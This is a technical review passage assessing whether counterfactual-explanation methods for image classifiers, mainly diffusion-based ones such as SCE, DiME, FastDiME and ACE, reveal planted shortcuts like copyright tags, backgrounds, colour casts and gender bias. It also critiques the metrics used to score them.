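Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also test whether the edits change the feature that matters most to the classifier. They pick out a dominant feature, for example the one that covers more of the picture, and compute

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

where $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the edits change it. If the background outweighs the square in 90% of the invented pictures and changes in 50% of the edits, the dominant rate is 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

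The ratio can exceed 100%. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer scored 103.9% on Square, which means its edits changed the dominant feature slightly more often than that feature dominated. A score above 100% is not an improvement, since a method that changed every feature in every picture would also get one.

The dominant rate measures how often counterfactuals reveal the shortcut only if the planted cue is the dominant feature. This holds in Square, where the background is both the cue and the larger feature. In the copyright-tag set, the cue is a small mark in a corner. If size decides which feature is dominant, the face is dominant there, and a high score means the edits mostly changed the face, so an audit that missed the tag every time could score well.

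The follow-up paper uses a more direct check, called a verified flip. Its method changes one feature from a ready-made list at a time. A flip counts only if the real classifier changes its label and a second reading of the edited picture confirms that the intended feature moved in the intended direction. The paper tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, with a planted shortcut based on jets of water. A simplified stand-in for the classifier had predicted 444 flips for the water jet and 309 for a feature that an automatic labelling tool named "hertfordshire". After verification, 92 and 4 remained. The check doesn't show that a person would recognise the feature in the edited picture.

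### Sparsity and diversity

An edit that changes the cue along with several other things leaves an observer unsure which change mattered. To measure this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe each picture by a list of meaningful numbers $e(x)$ and take the difference between original and edit, $\Delta = e(x) - e(\tilde{x})$. Then

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

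where the average leaves out the largest entry. For edit C, the largest change is 0.40 and the other three average 0.20, so the sparsity is 0.50. An edit that changes a single number scores 1, and one that changes all of them equally scores 0.

Edits A and B have the same sparsity, although A exposes the shortcut and B changes the feature the classifier was supposed to use. Edit D also has the same sparsity, because it is edit A shrunk a hundredfold and the formula depends only on the ratio between changes. High sparsity therefore doesn't show that an edit changed the shortcut or that the edit is large enough to see.

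Sparsity can also conflict with robust flips. The follow-up paper observes that if a classifier uses two features about equally, changing only one leaves the other as evidence for the original class, so either prediction is about equally likely. Changing both flips the label reliably but isn't sparse.

Diversity compares two edits of the same picture:

$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \mathrm{CosSim}(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

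Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If A, B, C and D were edits of one picture, the diversity would be 0.90 for A and B, 0.25 for A and C, and 0 for A and D.

Diverse edits can be useful because a classifier may have several flaws, and one edit is unlikely to show them all. But if a classifier relies on a single cue, an accurate audit should find the same change twice and get a diversity score near 0. A high score would then mean that at least one edit changed something the classifier hardly uses.

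Diversity can also reflect mere randomness, depending on how it is measured. Jeanneret and colleagues compared the visual appearance of five edits of each picture, including edits that failed to flip the label. DiME scored 0.213 and DiVE 0.044, although DiVE has a built-in mechanism for diversity and DiME relies only on the random noise of its diffusion model. Some of that difference may come from variation in details that don't affect the classifier.

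### Biased and unbiased classifiers

An older test compares edits for two classifiers, one trained on data with a planted correlation and one trained without it. In *xGEMs* (2018), the task was to tell black hair from blond. The training data for the biased classifier contained only black-haired men and blond women, while the other classifier learned from all the black-haired and blond faces in CelebA. An oracle then judged whether each edit had changed the person's gender, which gives the rate

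$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(\tilde{x}_i) \neq a_i\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the gender label of the original picture, $g$ is the oracle, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise.

The oracle's judgement of gender must not depend on hair colour. If it misjudged gender more often on blond faces, an edit that changed only the hair could look like a change of gender. The first version of the oracle missed one gender in 1.8% of blond faces but only 0.2% of black-haired ones. *xGEMs* recalibrated it so that both figures were 1.8%, which made it slightly less accurate. The recalibration evens out the errors only on real photographs, and the oracle may behave differently on edited ones.

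Gender changed in 43.2% of the edits for the biased classifier and 17.0% for the ordinary one. For blond women, the rate rose from 4.8% with the ordinary classifier to 50.2% with the biased one, as expected from the shortcut. For black-haired women, it was under 2% with both, also as expected, because if a classifier associates women with blond hair, an edit doesn't have to change their gender to get them classified as blond. For black-haired men, however, the rate was already 45.5% with the ordinary classifier, against 77.2% with the biased one. The ordinary classifier may have picked up CelebA's natural link between hair colour and gender, or the image generator may add feminine features whenever it makes hair blond, and it isn't possible to tell which from the rate alone.

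Rodríguez and colleagues ran a version with smiles, in which the biased classifier learned from smiling men and unsmiling women. They compared DiVE with xGEM+, the *xGEMs* method with an updated image generator. They also measured each classifier's bias directly, as the gap between its accuracy on men and on women.

| Edit towards | Classifier | Gender changed, DiVE | Gender changed, xGEM+ | Accuracy gap |
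|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Biased | 22% | 29% | 75 points |
| Smiling | Unbiased | 10% | 13% | 4 points |
| Not smiling | Biased | 36% | 33% | 67 points |
| Not smiling | Unbiased | 7% | 15% | 0 points |

The unbiased classifier is a control. For edits towards "not smiling", xGEM+ looks almost as good as DiVE on the biased classifier, but it changes gender twice as often as DiVE on the unbiased one. Subtracting each method's rate of gender changes on the unbiased classifier leaves 29 points for DiVE and 18 for xGEM+.

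Earlier work treated the highest rate on the biased classifier as the best result. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a classifier trained on biased data may rely on gender only partly, so a very high rate would overstate its bias. They prefer the method whose rate is closest to the accuracy gap. The gap is only a rough guide, because the two quantities measure different things. A man who isn't smiling already has the gender that the biased classifier associates with smiling, so even a perfect audit could leave his gender unchanged.

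### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues criticise this test as too extreme because it makes two attributes perfectly correlated and treats all the others as unrelated, whereas many of CelebA's attributes are partly correlated. For the same reason, they doubt that a network trained on CelebA is a reliable oracle for those attributes.

They also object to rewarding methods for changing few attributes. If a classifier relies on several spurious cues, a method that exposes them all will change many attributes and score worse than one that edits only the smile.

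Their replacement asks whether attributes change together in the edits as they do in the data. For a method $M_q$ that targets attribute $q$ (such as smiling), the change in another attribute $a$ is

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) - O_a(x)$$

where $O_a$ is the oracle's yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0. The change is therefore 1, 0 or −1. Over all the successful edits, they compute the correlation $c^{M}_{qa}$ between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ and compare it with the correlation $c_{qa}$ between the two labels in the data:

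$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa} \right|$$

A lower total is better. Suppose that five edits add a smile and five remove one. Lipstick appears in two of the edits that add a smile, disappears in two of those that remove one, and stays the same in the rest. The correlation between the changes in smiling and lipstick is then 0.63. If smiling and lipstick correlate at 0.40 in the data, lipstick adds the difference, 0.23, to the total.

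On CelebA's smile attribute, DiME scored 2.30 on Correlation Difference and DiVE, with the longer search, scored 2.36. The gap was larger on the older score, the number of attributes changed (3.72 against 4.63), and Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this score exaggerated DiME's advantage. The older score is still used. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* lists both, but describes the attribute count as the remedy for the limitations of Correlation Difference, which reverses the original argument.

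A more basic problem with using Correlation Difference to test audits is that it compares the edits with correlations in the data, which the classifier may not use. If the classifier ignores lipstick, an accurate audit should leave lipstick unchanged, but the score would penalise it. An image generator trained on CelebA could also score well by reproducing the dataset's correlations in its edits, whatever the classifier relies on.

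The formula also does not include a control model, and neither do the measures of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues. They did audit a smile classifier trained without the copyright tag, but they do not report a false-alarm rate, which they could have measured by running the same audit on tagged pictures and counting how often the tag changed.

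## Do diffusion counterfactuals reveal planted watermarks, backgrounds and colours?

In the fullest test of this question, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) compared ACE, DiME and FastDiME with their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). When the classifier had learned a planted cue, the three older methods mostly failed to find edits that robustly changed its answer. SCE usually found such edits, and when the cue was a background, they clearly changed it. It is less certain that SCE's edits change a planted watermark, because the published scores don't measure this directly.

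### The four-method comparison

Most of the audited classifiers were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned from publicly available weights. For the faces with the copyright tag, they also audited a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. All four methods used the same type of diffusion model. SCE differs from the others mainly because it searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier and forces its second edit of a picture to differ from its first.

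The table covers three planted cues, plus a smile classifier trained without the tag. "Robust flips" is the share of all attempted pictures in which the edit flips the predictions of both the classifier and its distilled copy.

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Robust flips | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, no tag (ResNet-18) | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | – |
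| | DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | – |
| | FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% | – |
| Smile with copyright tag (ResNet-18) | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 70.0% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 74.7% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 86.6% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.7% |
| Smile with copyright tag (vision transformer) | ACE | 59.0% | 54.6% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
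| | DiME | 90.0% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 87.5% |
| | FastDiME | 75.0% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 91.7% |
| | SCE | 66.5% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 100.0% |
| Square (ResNet-18) | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 36.7% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Camelyon17 (ResNet-18) | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 2.1% |
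| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 64.8% |

The paper gives no error bars, but nearly all its percentages for the tagged faces and Camelyon17 are consistent with a test of 200 pictures per method. At that sample size, chance alone can move a percentage by up to about seven points in either direction. Most of the gaps between SCE and the other methods on the tag are far larger.

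The non-adversarial rate and the choice of the Square dataset may both favour SCE. According to the supplement, Square partly tests whether a method is biased towards features that cover few pixels, a weakness that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues report in the older methods.

### The copyright tag

On the tagged faces with ResNet-18, DiME flipped the classifier's label in 88.5% of the pictures. If there were 200 pictures, that is 177 flips, and the distilled copy changed its answer on only 22 of them. Robust flips, where the copy's answer changes too, therefore make up 11% of DiME's attempts, which an auditor who looked only at the flip rate would miss. The robust rate was 8.5% for FastDiME and 19% for ACE. SCE flipped the label in 94% of the pictures, and the copy agreed every time.

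On the smile classifier without the tag, SCE had the lowest rate of robust flips and ACE the highest, so the older methods can edit a smile. They do worse when the classifier has learned to use the tag, and ACE's rate falls from 97% to 19%. The two experiments use different images as well as different classifiers, but both use CelebA faces and the same task, so the difficulty of editing faces can't explain a fall of that size.

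None of this shows that the edits changed the tag, since a new smile can also produce a robust flip. The dominant rate doesn't settle the question either, because Bender, Herrmann and colleagues never state which feature counts as dominant on the tagged faces. Their definition says a feature can be dominant because, for example, it has a large pixel footprint, and when discussing the results they describe dominant features as the large ones. By that standard the face is dominant. But in the supplement they call the tag "a very available feature" because its appearance and position hardly vary. They give a similar reason for the Square classifier's reliance on the background, which suggests that the tag could be the dominant feature here.

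Neither reading fits the other results well. With ResNet-18, the three older methods have dominant rates between 70.0% and 86.6%. If the face is dominant, these methods mostly changed the large feature, even though they are supposedly biased towards small ones. If the tag is dominant, they probably changed it in most of their flips, but the copy, which should also have learned to use the tag, seldom changed its prediction for DiME or FastDiME. We therefore can't use the dominant rate to determine how often each method exposes the tag.

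DiME's sparsity score falls from 73.0% on untagged faces, which are encoded as a list of 40 attributes, to 4.3% on tagged faces with ResNet-18. On the same tagged faces, FastDiME scores 7.9%, ACE 29.3% and SCE 72.5%. DiME's steep drop suggests that the tagged faces are encoded differently, perhaps as just two numbers, the change inside the tag's mask and the change outside it. With two numbers, sparsity is one minus the ratio of the smaller change to the larger. DiME's score would then mean that it altered both regions almost equally, and SCE's that it changed one region between three and four times as much as the other. That would make SCE's edits easier to interpret, but the score would be the same whether the tag or the face changed more.

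The direct evidence that SCE changes the tag is a set of pictures that Bender, Delzer and colleagues chose. It includes edits in both directions, from serious to smiling and back. The researchers do not report how many edits changed the tag, although the mask of the tag would have made counting easy.

SCE performs much worse on the vision transformer. It flips 66.5% of the pictures, and 63.9% of those flips carry over to the copy, so robust flips fall from 94% to 42.5%. ACE improves to 32.2%, and SCE's lead over the next best method shrinks from 75 points to 10. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe SCE's performance as fairly stable across the two networks, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The transformer may rely less on the tag, but there is no way to check because the comparison doesn't list either network's accuracy by group.

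### The background in Square

Square gives clearer evidence because its planted cue, the background, is also the larger feature. The dominant rate here therefore measures how often the edits change the cue.

ACE flipped only 3.4% of the pictures. DiME flipped 31.9%, but its dominant rate was 0, so none of its successful edits counted as a change to the background. FastDiME's dominant rate was 7.4%. SCE flipped every picture, the copy agreed on 96.1% of them, and its dominant rate was 103.9%.

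These figures limit how often the older methods could have exposed the background. The dominant rate is the share of successful edits that change the background, divided by the share of pictures in which the background outweighs the square. SCE's dominant rate is 103.9%, and its edits can't have changed the background more than 100% of the time, so the background outweighs the square in at most 100/103.9, or 96.2%, of the pictures. FastDiME's dominant rate is 7.4%, so at most 0.074 × 0.962, or about 7.1%, of its successful edits changed the background. Since it succeeded on 24% of the pictures, it exposed the background in at most 1.7% of them. The same calculation gives at most 1.2% for ACE and 0% for DiME.

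DiME's result could be worse than finding nothing, because it could lead an auditor to approve a model that relies on the background. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues report that the older methods tended to edit features that cover a small area, which in this dataset means the square. Where such an edit is visible, the auditor sees the square become darker or brighter, which is the feature the classifier is supposed to use.

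The auditor also has to interpret SCE's output. Its two edits of the same Square picture have a diversity score of 95.5%, so if one changed the background, the other changed something this classifier uses much less. SCE groups its edits by the direction of the change and puts the group with the largest average change first, which gives some guidance on which edit matters more.

### A second test on Square

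Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, reran the four methods on Square and added their own method, DiDAE. They report the share of attempts that flip both the classifier and a distilled copy, which corresponds to the robust flips above. Their classifier was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, and background and class matched in 98% of its training pictures.

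| Method | Robust flips on Square, 2025 | Robust flips on Square, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| FastDiME | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| SCE | 96.1% | 36.0% |
| DiDAE, directions fitted to labels | – | 17.5% |
| DiDAE, directions found without labels | – | 17.5% |

The older methods did about as badly as before, but SCE's rate fell by 60 points. The 2025 classifier started from pretrained weights, which may explain some of the difference. SCE still came first, but its near-perfect result on Square evidently depends on details of the set-up.

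DiDAE works differently from the other methods. It doesn't follow the classifier's gradient through the denoising steps. Instead, a separate pretrained network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers $z$. DiDAE splits the space of possible lists into directions $v_k$, each of which should correspond to one visual feature. It then fits a linear stand-in for the classifier, with score $w^\top z$, and moves along a single direction until that score is exactly reversed:

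$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\, v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ gives $w^\top z' = -w^\top z$, so the stand-in's prediction changes. A diffusion model then generates the image that corresponds to $z'$. Because each edit uses one direction, the auditor gets a separate image for each feature.

The less the classifier uses a feature, the longer the step needed to reverse its score. Suppose a picture's score is 1, and the stand-in gives the background direction a weight of 2 and the square direction a weight of 0.1. Reversing the score to −1 takes a step of length 1 along the background direction but 20 along the square direction. A step that long may go beyond what the diffusion model can draw. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits leave the range the decoder can handle, and give this as one reason why DiDAE scores below SCE.

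The Square benchmark doesn't test whether DiDAE can discover an unknown cue, because the method's encoder for this dataset was trained to predict all four latent factors, including background brightness. Even the version that finds its directions without labels uses this encoder. In the examples shown, that version finds one direction for the square's brightness and another for the background's, but mixes the two coordinates. Bender and Morik don't report how often the edits that flipped the classifier's prediction changed the background.

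They also tested a linear classifier built directly on the encoder. DiDAE robustly flipped 22.5% of the pictures when its directions were fitted to labels and 10% when they were not, compared with 6% for DiME, 5% for FastDiME and none for ACE. They left out SCE because its distillation step doesn't suit such a classifier.

DiDAE's main advantage is speed. On one high-end graphics processor, it made about 64 edits of Square pictures per second, compared with about 3 for FastDiME and about 0.02 each for ACE, DiME and SCE. Auditing 1,000 pictures would take about 16 seconds with DiDAE and roughly 14 hours with SCE.

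### The colour cast in Camelyon17

On the tissue images, DiME had the highest flip rate (93%). SCE had the lowest (53%) but the highest non-adversarial rate (100%). SCE was only slightly ahead on robust flips, with 53% against 46.5% for FastDiME and 41.5% for DiME.

The methods differ more clearly in their dominant rates, which are about 65% for FastDiME and SCE, 12.8% for ACE and 2.1% for DiME. The paper doesn't name the dominant feature for this set either, but it is more likely to be the colour cast, which covers the whole image. If so, FastDiME and SCE exposed the cue about equally often among the pictures they flipped, but FastDiME flipped more. Over all attempts, FastDiME would have changed the colour in up to 50% of the pictures and SCE in up to 34%. However, 40% of FastDiME's flips did not carry over to the copy, so some of its colour changes may have had little to do with the flip.

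Even when the colour changes, an observer may find it hard to tell what the classifier responded to. The sparsity scores of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues compare the changes in the oracle's numbers for cancer and for the hospital. SCE's 58% means that the smaller change was, on average, 42% as large as the bigger one, compared with 54% for DiME. Most edits therefore shift the signs of cancer and the hospital's appearance together, so a person comparing two purple and pink images would have to work out which of these cues the classifier was using.

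*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) again reports results for the four methods on Camelyon17. The non-adversarial rates for ACE, DiME and SCE are within five points of the earlier ones, but FastDiME's fell from 60% to 36%, although its implied flip rate is almost unchanged at about 75%. The most likely explanation is that the network used to check the edits changed. Zeid and Bender trained theirs in much the same way as the smoothed copy that guides their own method. The share of flips that carry over clearly depends on the network chosen for the check, and a smoothed one may favour SCE and its successor.

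That successor, SCE-LITE-HQ, uses PathLDM, a pretrained generator of tissue images. Training a generator on the skewed pictures instead could teach it to change cancer and colour together. SCE-LITE-HQ's edits flipped the checking network's prediction for 47.5% of the pictures, against 50.5% for SCE, so flipping predictions about as often doesn't require a generator that has learned the planted correlation. Zeid and Bender say the edits expose the confounding factors, but they support this with selected pictures and give no dominant rate.

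### Waterbirds and coloured MNIST

Waterbirds and coloured MNIST are among the best-known test sets for shortcuts, but neither appears in the experiments of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, of Zeid and Bender, or of Bender and Morik. Square is the nearest substitute for coloured MNIST, since the cue in both is a plain background, but it has only two classes. In coloured MNIST, with ten digits and ten background colours, an edit has to reach the particular colour the classifier associates with the new digit, which may be harder than making the background darker in Square.

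*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text-guided method, LDCE. Its main experiments use ImageNet, celebrity faces, pets and flowers, and none involves a planted shortcut. Text-guided methods may still suit Waterbirds, because their generators were trained on photographs of a very wide range of subjects.

LDCE has a filter that matters for shortcut audits. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the noise twice, with and without a text prompt that names the new class. The difference between the two predictions shows what the diffusion model associates with that class. To remove adversarial noise, LDCE compares this difference with the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle between them is too large. On ImageNet, 98.4% of the edits reached the intended class without the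 filter and 83% to 84% with it.

The same filter could remove evidence of a shortcut. A text-to-image model probably associates waterbirds with water, so a classifier's gradient towards a watery background might well pass. But the model is unlikely to associate the digit seven with a green background, or a smile with a bold copyright tag. If a classifier relies on one of those cues, the filter may remove the gradient towards it as noise. Experimenters most often plant arbitrary cues like these, so a test on coloured MNIST would be especially informative for LDCE.

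LDCE can find errors that nobody planted. Farid and colleagues took photographs that a standard ImageNet classifier had mislabelled and used LDCE to edit them towards the correct label. The edits suggested, for example, that the classifier missed young bald eagles because they lack the adult's white head, and that it mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas. To confirm these errors on real photographs, they collected 50 of each kind from the internet. The classifier got 88% of the young eagles and 74% of the spoons wrong.

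Hinns and Martens ran the closest thing to a diffusion test of a Waterbirds-style cue. They used a diffusion model to replace the water with grass in ImageNet photographs of rowing boats. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, changed its answer for 68.8% of the river regions and 71.5% of the sea regions. This looks like strong reliance on water, but the diffusion model sometimes damaged other parts of the picture. In one example it altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text on top of the grass. They also didn't try replacing the water with different water, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from editing the picture itself. Because they chose the region and its replacement themselves, the test confirms a suspicion about the background but doesn't have to discover the cue.

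### Counterfactual Frequency tables

That experiment belongs to a different approach to auditing. To build a Counterfactual Frequency table, Hinns and Martens divide each picture into named regions, edit one region at a time, and count how often the classifier's answer changes. For a region name $l$, the count is

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{region } j \text{ of picture } x \text{ has name } l, \text{ and editing it changes the class}\big]$$

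The edit can be a blur, a new colour or a patch drawn by a generative model. The auditor chooses it without using the classifier. This avoids the search problems that make DiME fail on Square, but the auditor has to supply suitable region names and a suitable edit.

On coloured MNIST, the table gives the background a frequency of 100% for every digit. The edit changes the background's colour, so the result shows that the classifier responds to that colour. A heatmap could highlight the same region, but it wouldn't show whether the colour, the texture or the outline left by the digit mattered. Hinns and Martens argue this point but don't make heatmaps for comparison. Their method also relied on a fixed rule that took the most common pixel value as the background, and the experimenters had already decided to recolour it. A diffusion audit would have to discover both the region and the property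 that matters.

They also planted a watermark in a classifier that separates horses from zebras. The mark appeared in 10% of the horse training pictures, or about 5% of the whole training set. A segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) located watermarks using the prompt "watermark", and a diffusion model painted over the regions it found. Erasing watermarks changed the classifier's answer in 1.2% of the pictures, which ranked the watermark seventh, behind regions such as trees, grass and fences. But common regions have more chances to change an answer. When changes were counted as a share of the times each region was detected, the watermark ranked first, at 24.5%.

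This is weaker evidence than the watermark's first place suggests. Banners, which nobody planted, came second with 23.8%. The edits also differed, since the diffusion model erased watermarks while other regions were only blurred. There was no control classifier trained without watermarks. Erasing the mark is also a demanding test, because the picture still shows a horse. A classifier with about 95% accuracy must recognise most horses without the mark, so erasing it changes the prediction only where the mark was decisive. Pasting the mark onto zebras would show whether it is enough to make the classifier predict "horse", but a frequency table covers only regions already in the picture.

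In another experiment, with marks in 25% of the pictures, Hinns and Martens broke the results down by corner. The flips skewed slightly to the left, with 29.6% at the bottom left, 25.9% at the top left and 22.2% in each of the right-hand corners. These percentages fit 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27, a difference of three between left and right, so the skew could easily be chance.

For backgrounds, Hinns and Martens used action photographs in which every climbing picture in the training data shows a rock wall. The classifier scored 99.4% on the training pictures and 21.4% on test pictures with different settings. Blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed answers in the climbing class, and blurring trees, the next most common, for 11.7%. Rock is correctly ranked first, though some of its lead may come from how many of the pictures contain it. Blurring also affects strongly textured regions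 more than smooth ones, as they acknowledge.

### Small, large and overlapping cues

Judged by robust flips, the diffusion audits did not consistently expose a small mark in a corner more easily than a colour spread over the object, though that order might seem likely. DiME and FastDiME did far better on Camelyon17, where the cue overlaps the cells, than on the tag or on Square. ACE did about equally well on the tag and Camelyon17 with ResNet-18, and found almost nothing on Square. SCE's results are closer to the expected order, with at least 94% on both the tag and the 2025 version of Square, and 53% on Camelyon17.

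A robust flip does not necessarily expose the planted cue, and the evidence of exposure varies with the type of cue. The dominant rate shows that SCE changed the large background in Square and that DiME did not. FastDiME and SCE probably changed the overlapping colour in Camelyon17 in many of their flips, but usually along with the signs of cancer. The only evidence for the small tag is a set of selected pictures.

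The three test sets also differ in more than the size and position of the cue. They contain faces, simple drawings and microscope images, and each has its own classifier and generator. Any of these differences could explain DiME's better result on Camelyon17. A cleaner experiment would keep the faces and the task the same and plant a corner tag, a tinted background or a tinted skin tone in turn. It would also help if another group ran it, since Bender co-authored every comparison of the four methods described above.

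## Do they reveal planted shortcuts in face and medical images?

Watermarks and plain backgrounds are easy to locate and measure, but a person's gender, a pacemaker or the angle of an X-ray is harder because such cues take many forms and can overlap with the feature the classifier should use. Counterfactual edits respond when researchers plant cues like these, but most of the evidence comes from tests that differ from an open diffusion audit. The face studies that planted a cue mainly used autoencoders, an older type of image generator. In the medical studies, researchers specified which cue the editing method should change.

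Erasing pacemakers from images can test whether a heart model relies on them, but the auditor has to suspect pacemakers first. A method that works well for this can still be useless for an open audit, which has to find cues that nobody has identified in advance.

### The gender-biased smile classifier

In the smile test by Rodríguez and colleagues, the biased classifier was trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. DiVE compresses a face into 128 numbers, searches for a small change to those numbers that flips the classifier's prediction, and redraws the face. It receives no information about gender, which is used only when the oracle scores the results.

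The comparison also included Progressive Exaggeration, a method built on a generative adversarial network (a generator trained to fool a second network that detects fakes). For each method, the table shows the percentage of edits that changed gender on the biased classifier minus the percentage that did so on the unbiased one.

| Edit towards | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
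| Smiling | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Not smiling | 27 | 18 | 29 |

All three methods respond to the planted bias, but DiVE outperforms the other two in only one direction. Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same pictures as the classifier, so the generator could also learn to link gender with smiling. DiVE's generator was not trained on the biased selection.

The final gender of the edited faces makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because much of the difference between the classifiers could come from which faces entered the test. For edits towards "smiling", the oracle classed 89% of DiVE's results as men with the biased classifier and 42% with the unbiased one. But only 22% of the edits on the biased classifier changed gender, so at least 67% of those pictures must have shown men before editing.

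Rodríguez and colleagues also built versions of DiVE that avoid the obvious answer, such as adding a smile to explain a smile classifier. These versions estimate which of the 128 numbers influence the classifier most and restrict which of them each edit may change. On an ordinary classifier for the label "young", 51% of the edits from the best version flipped the classifier without changing the person's apparent age, compared with 44% for plain DiVE and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration. The design assumes the most influential feature is the legitimate one. If a classifier relies mostly on a shortcut, freezing its most influential features could hide that shortcut from the auditor. The gender test used plain DiVE, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

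### DiME on ordinary faces

In DiME's main experiments, Jeanneret and colleagues used ordinary CelebA classifiers, none with a planted bias. They scored the edits by Correlation Difference, where lower is better. On smiles, DiME scored 2.30, only slightly better than DiVE's 2.36.

That gap is too small to mean much. Weng and colleagues later varied FastDiME's settings on 4,000 faces, and changing only the step at which its mask takes effect moved the score between 1.80 and 2.08. Their full comparison also gives different rankings for different labels:

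| Method | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (two versions) | 1.73 and 1.56 | 2.94 and 2.82 |
| FastDiME | 1.91 | 3.80 |
| DiME | 2.30 | 3.27 |

No method in these experiments gets a list of cues, so the edits aren't limited to cues chosen in advance. But without a planted cue, a good score can't show that DiME or FastDiME would expose a classifier's gender bias.

### Counterfactual alignment

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, automate the inspection of the edited pictures. They make a counterfactual for one classifier and pass it to many others, each trained to recognise a different attribute. If an edit meant to lower the "smiling" score also lowers the "arched eyebrows" score, the two classifiers probably share a feature.

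The generator is again an autoencoder, this time a VQ-GAN. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers $z_0$, and a decoder $D$ turns such a list back into a picture. The method moves the list against the gradient of the audited classifier $f_b$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

It increases the step size $\lambda$ until the classifier's score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. Then it compares the effect on another classifier $f_1$ with the effect on the audited one:

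$$\text{Relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a classifier's score from the unedited picture, as redrawn by the decoder, to the edited one. A value near 1 means both scores fell by about the same amount, and 0 means $f_1$'s score didn't move. A negative value means the two scores moved in opposite directions.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the classifier instead of the data. They added 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to that of a smile classifier:

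$$f_{\text{biased}}(x) = f_{\text{smiling}}(x) + 0.3\, f_{\text{arched eyebrows}}(x)$$

This guarantees that the classifier uses the cue, whereas training on skewed data does not. On the example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 with the original smile classifier to 0.97 with the biased one, and the eyebrows visibly changed. By the formula, the eyebrow term accounts for about 29% (0.3 × 0.97) of the fall in the biased score, and the smile accounts for the rest.

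However, the test is easier to pass than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues detect the bias with the same eyebrow classifier they added to create it. Even an adversarial change that fooled this classifier would have produced a high relative change. A separately trained eyebrow classifier would have been a better check. One face is also little evidence of how often the method succeeds.

The method can also screen for many cues at once. Cohen and colleagues ran it on existing CelebA classifiers, with 400 pictures per attribute. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels, but the edits showed little link between them. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels, yet edits for one also changed the other. If these readings are right, they support the objection to Correlation Difference that the associations a classifier learns need not match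 the correlations in its data, but nobody checked them with another method.

The Waterbirds test, where the background is the planted cue, compared a standard classifier with one trained by GroupDRO, a method that minimises the error in the worst-performing group. The relative change for a classifier that recognises water fell from 0.35 with the standard classifier to 0.25 with the GroupDRO one. The GroupDRO classifier was also more accurate on pictures whose backgrounds contradict the bird, so the drop is in the expected direction. Without a control model trained on unrelated backgrounds, it isn't clear how much of the remaining 0.25 reflects reliance on water. The water classifier was also trained on Waterbirds pictures, so it may respond to the birds.

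The blond-hair results suggest that the method can miss a cue. The relative change for "male" was −0.081 with a standard classifier and −0.039 with one trained using FLAC, a method that discourages the use of gender. On pictures chosen so that hair and gender contradict the usual pattern, FLAC raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.77 to 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive picture above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An improvement that large suggests the standard classifier had relied substantially on gender, but an auditor would probably have dismissed a relative change of −0.081.

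Counterfactual alignment therefore falls between an open audit and a test of a named cue. The audited classifier guides the edits without any hint about the cue, but the automatic screening can flag only attributes that already have a trained classifier. The generator must also be able to produce the change. Cohen and colleagues report that their Waterbirds generator, trained on a broad collection of photographs, had difficulty altering the birds' features.

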